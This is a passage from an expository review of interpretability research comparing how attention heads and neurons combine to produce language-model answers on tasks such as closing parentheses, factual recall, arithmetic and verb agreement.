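If $h\cdot s$ is 7, and $h\cdot d_w$ is 1 for the right token and 0 for the others, the component gives the right token a logit of 8 and the wrong ones 7. The component would look unselective, but the shared 7 raises all four tokens relative to the rest of the vocabulary. The model has to predict both that a closing parenthesis comes next and how many, and promoting all four tokens is a reasonable way to do the first. Precision compares only the four parenthesis tokens with each other, so it treats this contribution as noise.

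### Outweighed or too weak

The claim that unreliable components outweigh reliable ones is partly true by definition. If the logits are a sum and the model prefers a wrong token, the contributions favouring that token must total more than those favouring the right one, so the claim fits every error in which at least one component favours the right token. For example, the reliable heads might put the right token 3 logits ahead and everything else might put it 4 behind. Stronger reliable heads or weaker unreliable ones would fix the error equally well, so we can't tell from the sum which are at fault.

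Amplifying the reliable heads can't settle this either, because it should help whether they are unusually weak or face unusually strong opposition. To find out which, researchers would have to compare prompts the model gets right with similar prompts it gets wrong, and check whether the contributions to the right token are smaller in the failures or the contributions to the wrong one are larger.

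There is another problem with the claim that models fail despite having sound mechanisms, which by definition are accurate on more than one sub-task. GPT-2 Medium has no head or neuron that is accurate on both four parentheses and another sub-task, yet amplifying ten of its heads was enough to correct its answers on four parentheses. The same is true of Llama 2's heads, although three of its neurons meet the definition. The correction in both models seems to have come from the combined effect of heads that don't individually meet it. This supports the idea that predictions are sums of unselective contributions more than the idea that noise hides a few sound components.

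In Pythia, RASteer and the ranking by patching each found five heads that corrected the model, with one head in common. Rai and colleagues removed the shared head and amplified each remaining set of four separately, and either set was enough to reach about 100% on four parentheses. They interpret this as redundancy, and it does show that at least eight heads contain a usable signal.

The amplification result doesn't show that Pythia has two complete ways of closing parentheses. While one set was amplified, the other set and the rest of the model still ran at normal strength. Pythia also got 83% of these prompts right without amplification, so each set only had to add enough to correct the remaining prompts. If accuracy stayed the same when researchers switched off each set separately, that would be better evidence that the model can do without either one.

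### Facts and arithmetic as sums of partial answers

The idea that many inadequate contributions can add up to a good answer predates RASteer. *Summing Up the Facts* examines prompts like "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and describes the model's factual recall as additive. This means that several components each raise the right answer's logit but differ in which other tokens they raise, and their sum favours the right answer even if some of them raise another token's logit more.

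Some heads mostly attend to the Colosseum and raise tokens related to it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others mostly attend to the word "country" and raise the names of many countries, regardless of the building. A third group does both. The feed-forward layers together also raise many countries, but they don't raise the right one more than the others. All of these components raise "Italy", so it ranks first.

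A toy example from the same paper shows how imprecise components can combine to make a precise model. Suppose a model has to recognise multiples of 6. One component adds 1 to the score of every even number, another adds 1 to the score of every multiple of 3, and the model answers "yes" if the total exceeds 1.5. Both components have perfect recall, but the first has a precision of only 1/3, because two out of three even numbers aren't multiples of 6, and the second has a precision of 1/2. Together they make no mistakes. Ranking by precision would place both components low, and calling either faulty would be misleading.

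But some contributions to wrong answers serve no such purpose. A head that promotes the sport an athlete plays will promote "basketball" even for the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". *Summing Up the Facts* calls this misfiring. This misfiring is closer to what Rai and colleagues mean by interference, because "basketball" isn't the right kind of answer.

The paper suggests that training leaves so much noise in place because, with softmax, it adds little to the loss when the right token is far ahead. If the right token leads a rival by 10 logits, raising the rival by 1 increases the training loss from about 0.00005 to 0.00012. When the two tokens are nearly tied, the same change increases the loss by thousands of times as much. Many small contributions to wrong tokens can therefore persist on prompts where the right one has a large lead, and they may change the answer on harder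 prompts. This is a plausible explanation for errors on four parentheses, but neither paper tests it.

Arithmetic is a more detailed case because researchers have identified what many of the individual neurons do. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used patching to find the components that matter for prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, concentrating on Llama3-8B. Few attention heads had much effect, and those that did mostly copied the numbers and the operator to the last position. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the model then wrote the answer there.

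Within those layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on a given operator. Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes the tokens for those numbers more likely. Others respond when the first number is even or falls in a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules are largely independent and each makes the right answer only slightly more likely.

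Ablation supports the claim that these rules work together. Switching off all the neurons that follow one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts the rule applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The model still answered many of those prompts correctly, partly because other rules supported the same answer and partly because some neurons hadn't responded to every prompt they should have. Switching off neurons from several rules relevant to the same prompt did far more damage than switching off the same number of neurons with irrelevant rules.

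When the model gets an arithmetic prompt wrong, it doesn't seem to lack suitable neurons. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers and found that the incorrect ones had more relevant neurons on average, but that these neurons added slightly less in total to the right answer's logit. Rai and colleagues similarly argue that the useful components exist but are outweighed by others. The arithmetic result only partly supports this interference account, because it points to a weak push toward the right answer, and Nikankin and colleagues didn't report how strongly the same neurons promoted the wrong one.

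The two studies seem to disagree about which components matter, since RASteer improved arithmetic by amplifying heads. Both used Pythia-6.9b and Llama3-8B, so the choice of model doesn't explain this. Part of the explanation may be that amplifying these heads makes numbers in general more likely, or brings more information about the operands to the last position, while neurons still determine most of the answer. That would fit the small improvements in Llama3-8B. But Pythia's accuracy on multiplication rose by 20 points, so amplifying heads can help even on a task where neurons write the answer.

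### Heads whose role depends on other heads

Labelling a component as reliable or unreliable assumes that its role is fairly stable. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assumption in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained gates that can reduce the output of attention heads, and used the gates to classify each head as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant.

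For each of three tasks, they trained the gates ten times from different starting points. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model, as percentages of all heads.

| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one run | Interfering in every run | Interfering in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% | 0.6% | 22.2% |
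| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% | 1.0% | 21.2% |

Almost no head interfered in every run, but a large share interfered in at least one. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several small sets of heads with little overlap, each of which can do the task, and that the same head can help or hurt depending on which others are active. This is stronger evidence for redundancy than the two sets in Pythia, because the gates can close completely, which shows whether the model can do the task without a given head.

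The table is also evidence against a simple version of the interference account, in which a fixed group of faulty heads interferes with a fixed group of sound ones. The account could still be right about the unmodified model, where every head runs at full strength. When Nam and colleagues switched off the heads with the highest interference scores, the correct text became more likely. But silencing one interfering head might cause another to interfere, or make a previously harmful head useful.

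Training the gates may exaggerate how much roles change, since either of two redundant heads can end up with the open gate. The "at least one" columns may also exaggerate it, because each head could qualify in any of ten runs. The differences between tasks are better supported, because they were similar in all four models. On average, 52.6% of heads were facilitating for mathematics and 25.6% for syntax, so how widely a model spreads its work across heads depends heavily on the task.

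### Findings of concentration

Other studies report that a few components account for most of a behaviour. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B that determine whether it chooses a smaller reward soon or a larger one later. When they patched components between 71 pairs of prompts, four components had a clearly larger effect on the choice than the rest.

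This can still fit the idea that models rely on many components, because each of the four is an entire layer. Two are attention layers with 32 heads each, and two are feed-forward layers with nearly 10,000 neurons each. Within those layers, a handful of units might produce the whole effect, or thousands might each contribute a little. Patching a whole layer can't distinguish the two cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues list tracing the effect to smaller units as future work.

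The preference is also spread across more layers than the four leading components suggest. Four different methods agreed on layers 17 to 35, which is more than half of the model. From many of the same layers, the researchers could also read off how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far, which is unrelated to the preference. These layers may matter for many judgments, so their large effect doesn't mean they specialise in choices about time.

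*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of concentration because it examines single neurons. The task is to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, as in "The parents are". The researchers ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by estimated effect, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the activations of all the others with averages. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right form. Replacing only those neurons removed almost all of the preference. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons, and the count of 200 treats a neuron at each token position as a separate unit, so it is a tiny share of the total.

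The number of units needed depends strongly on what counts as a unit. If the units are the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output instead of its neurons, a comparable result takes about 100 times as many. Each neuron writes to many output coordinates, so a computation that involves few neurons can affect thousands of coordinates. The same behaviour therefore looks concentrated when the units are neurons and widely spread when they are output coordinates.

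The number also depends on how well the researchers rank the units. Arora and colleagues first estimated each neuron's effect with an older method, then with a more accurate one called RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when computing gradients. With the RelP ranking, they needed fewer neurons for the same performance. The model was the same, so a poor ranking can make a task look more distributed than it is. This may partly explain why Rai and colleagues needed thousands of head-position pairs to reproduce the GPT-2 models' behaviour on some sub-tasks. They might have found much smaller sets with a different patching score.

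The table sets out what each study measured. "Total effect" here includes a component's influence through later components.

| Study | Task | Unit | Measure | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues | closing parentheses | head or neuron | direct contribution | few components are accurate on more than one sub-task |
| *Summing Up the Facts* | recalling facts | head, or all feed-forward layers together | mainly direct contribution | partial answers add up |
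| Nikankin and colleagues | arithmetic | neuron | total effect | about 200 neurons per layer suffice |
| Nam and colleagues | syntax, common sense, mathematics | head | effect of gating heads together | roles depend on other heads |
| Arora and colleagues | verb agreement | neuron at one token position | total effect | about 200 neurons suffice |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | choices over time | whole layer | total effect | four layers stand apart |

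Most of these findings are compatible. The 200 neurons for verb agreement and the 200 per layer for arithmetic (about 3,200 over 16 layers) come from similar Llama models, but the verb task has two possible answers and the arithmetic task has about a thousand. A model may need many more neurons to single out one number than to choose between "is" and "are". Closing parentheses falls between the two tasks, with four main candidate answers.

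The same head can also score differently on direct and total effects. In *Summing Up the Facts*, the heads that respond to the word "country" raise the right answer's logit directly. Patching in their outputs from a prompt about another subject didn't reduce performance on average, because their outputs are much the same whatever the subject. Patching would therefore rate these heads as unimportant, while a score based on direct contributions would rate them higher. Both results are correct, but the patching experiment measures only the part of the task that distinguishes one subject from another.

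None of these pairs of studies is in direct conflict, because no pair reaches different results for the same task, units and measure. The disagreement over heads and neurons in arithmetic comes closest. It is unclear how far the findings extend to larger models. Rai and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters, but Nikankin and colleagues report similar results for a 70-billion-parameter model, which makes it less likely that the additive picture holds only for small models.

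Interventions can make a task look more concentrated than it normally is, because the few units that are enough to change a behaviour aren't necessarily the ones the model relies on. Ernst and colleagues could switch on a task with 4 to 32 coordinates of the heads' outputs, much as Suau and colleagues could introduce a concept with a few expert units. In a separate experiment with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, Ernst and colleagues selected 256 coordinates for each of 150 concepts that they could steer. The concepts ranged from grammar to informal speech, but 81 coordinates appeared in more than 80% of the sets. These coordinates can't represent any one concept, and they may affect how the model expresses concepts in general. Related concepts tended to share more coordinates, so the rest of each set seems more specific. But Ernst and colleagues selected the coordinates only for their ability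 to produce a concept, and didn't test whether the model still expresses it in ordinary use when those coordinates are switched off.
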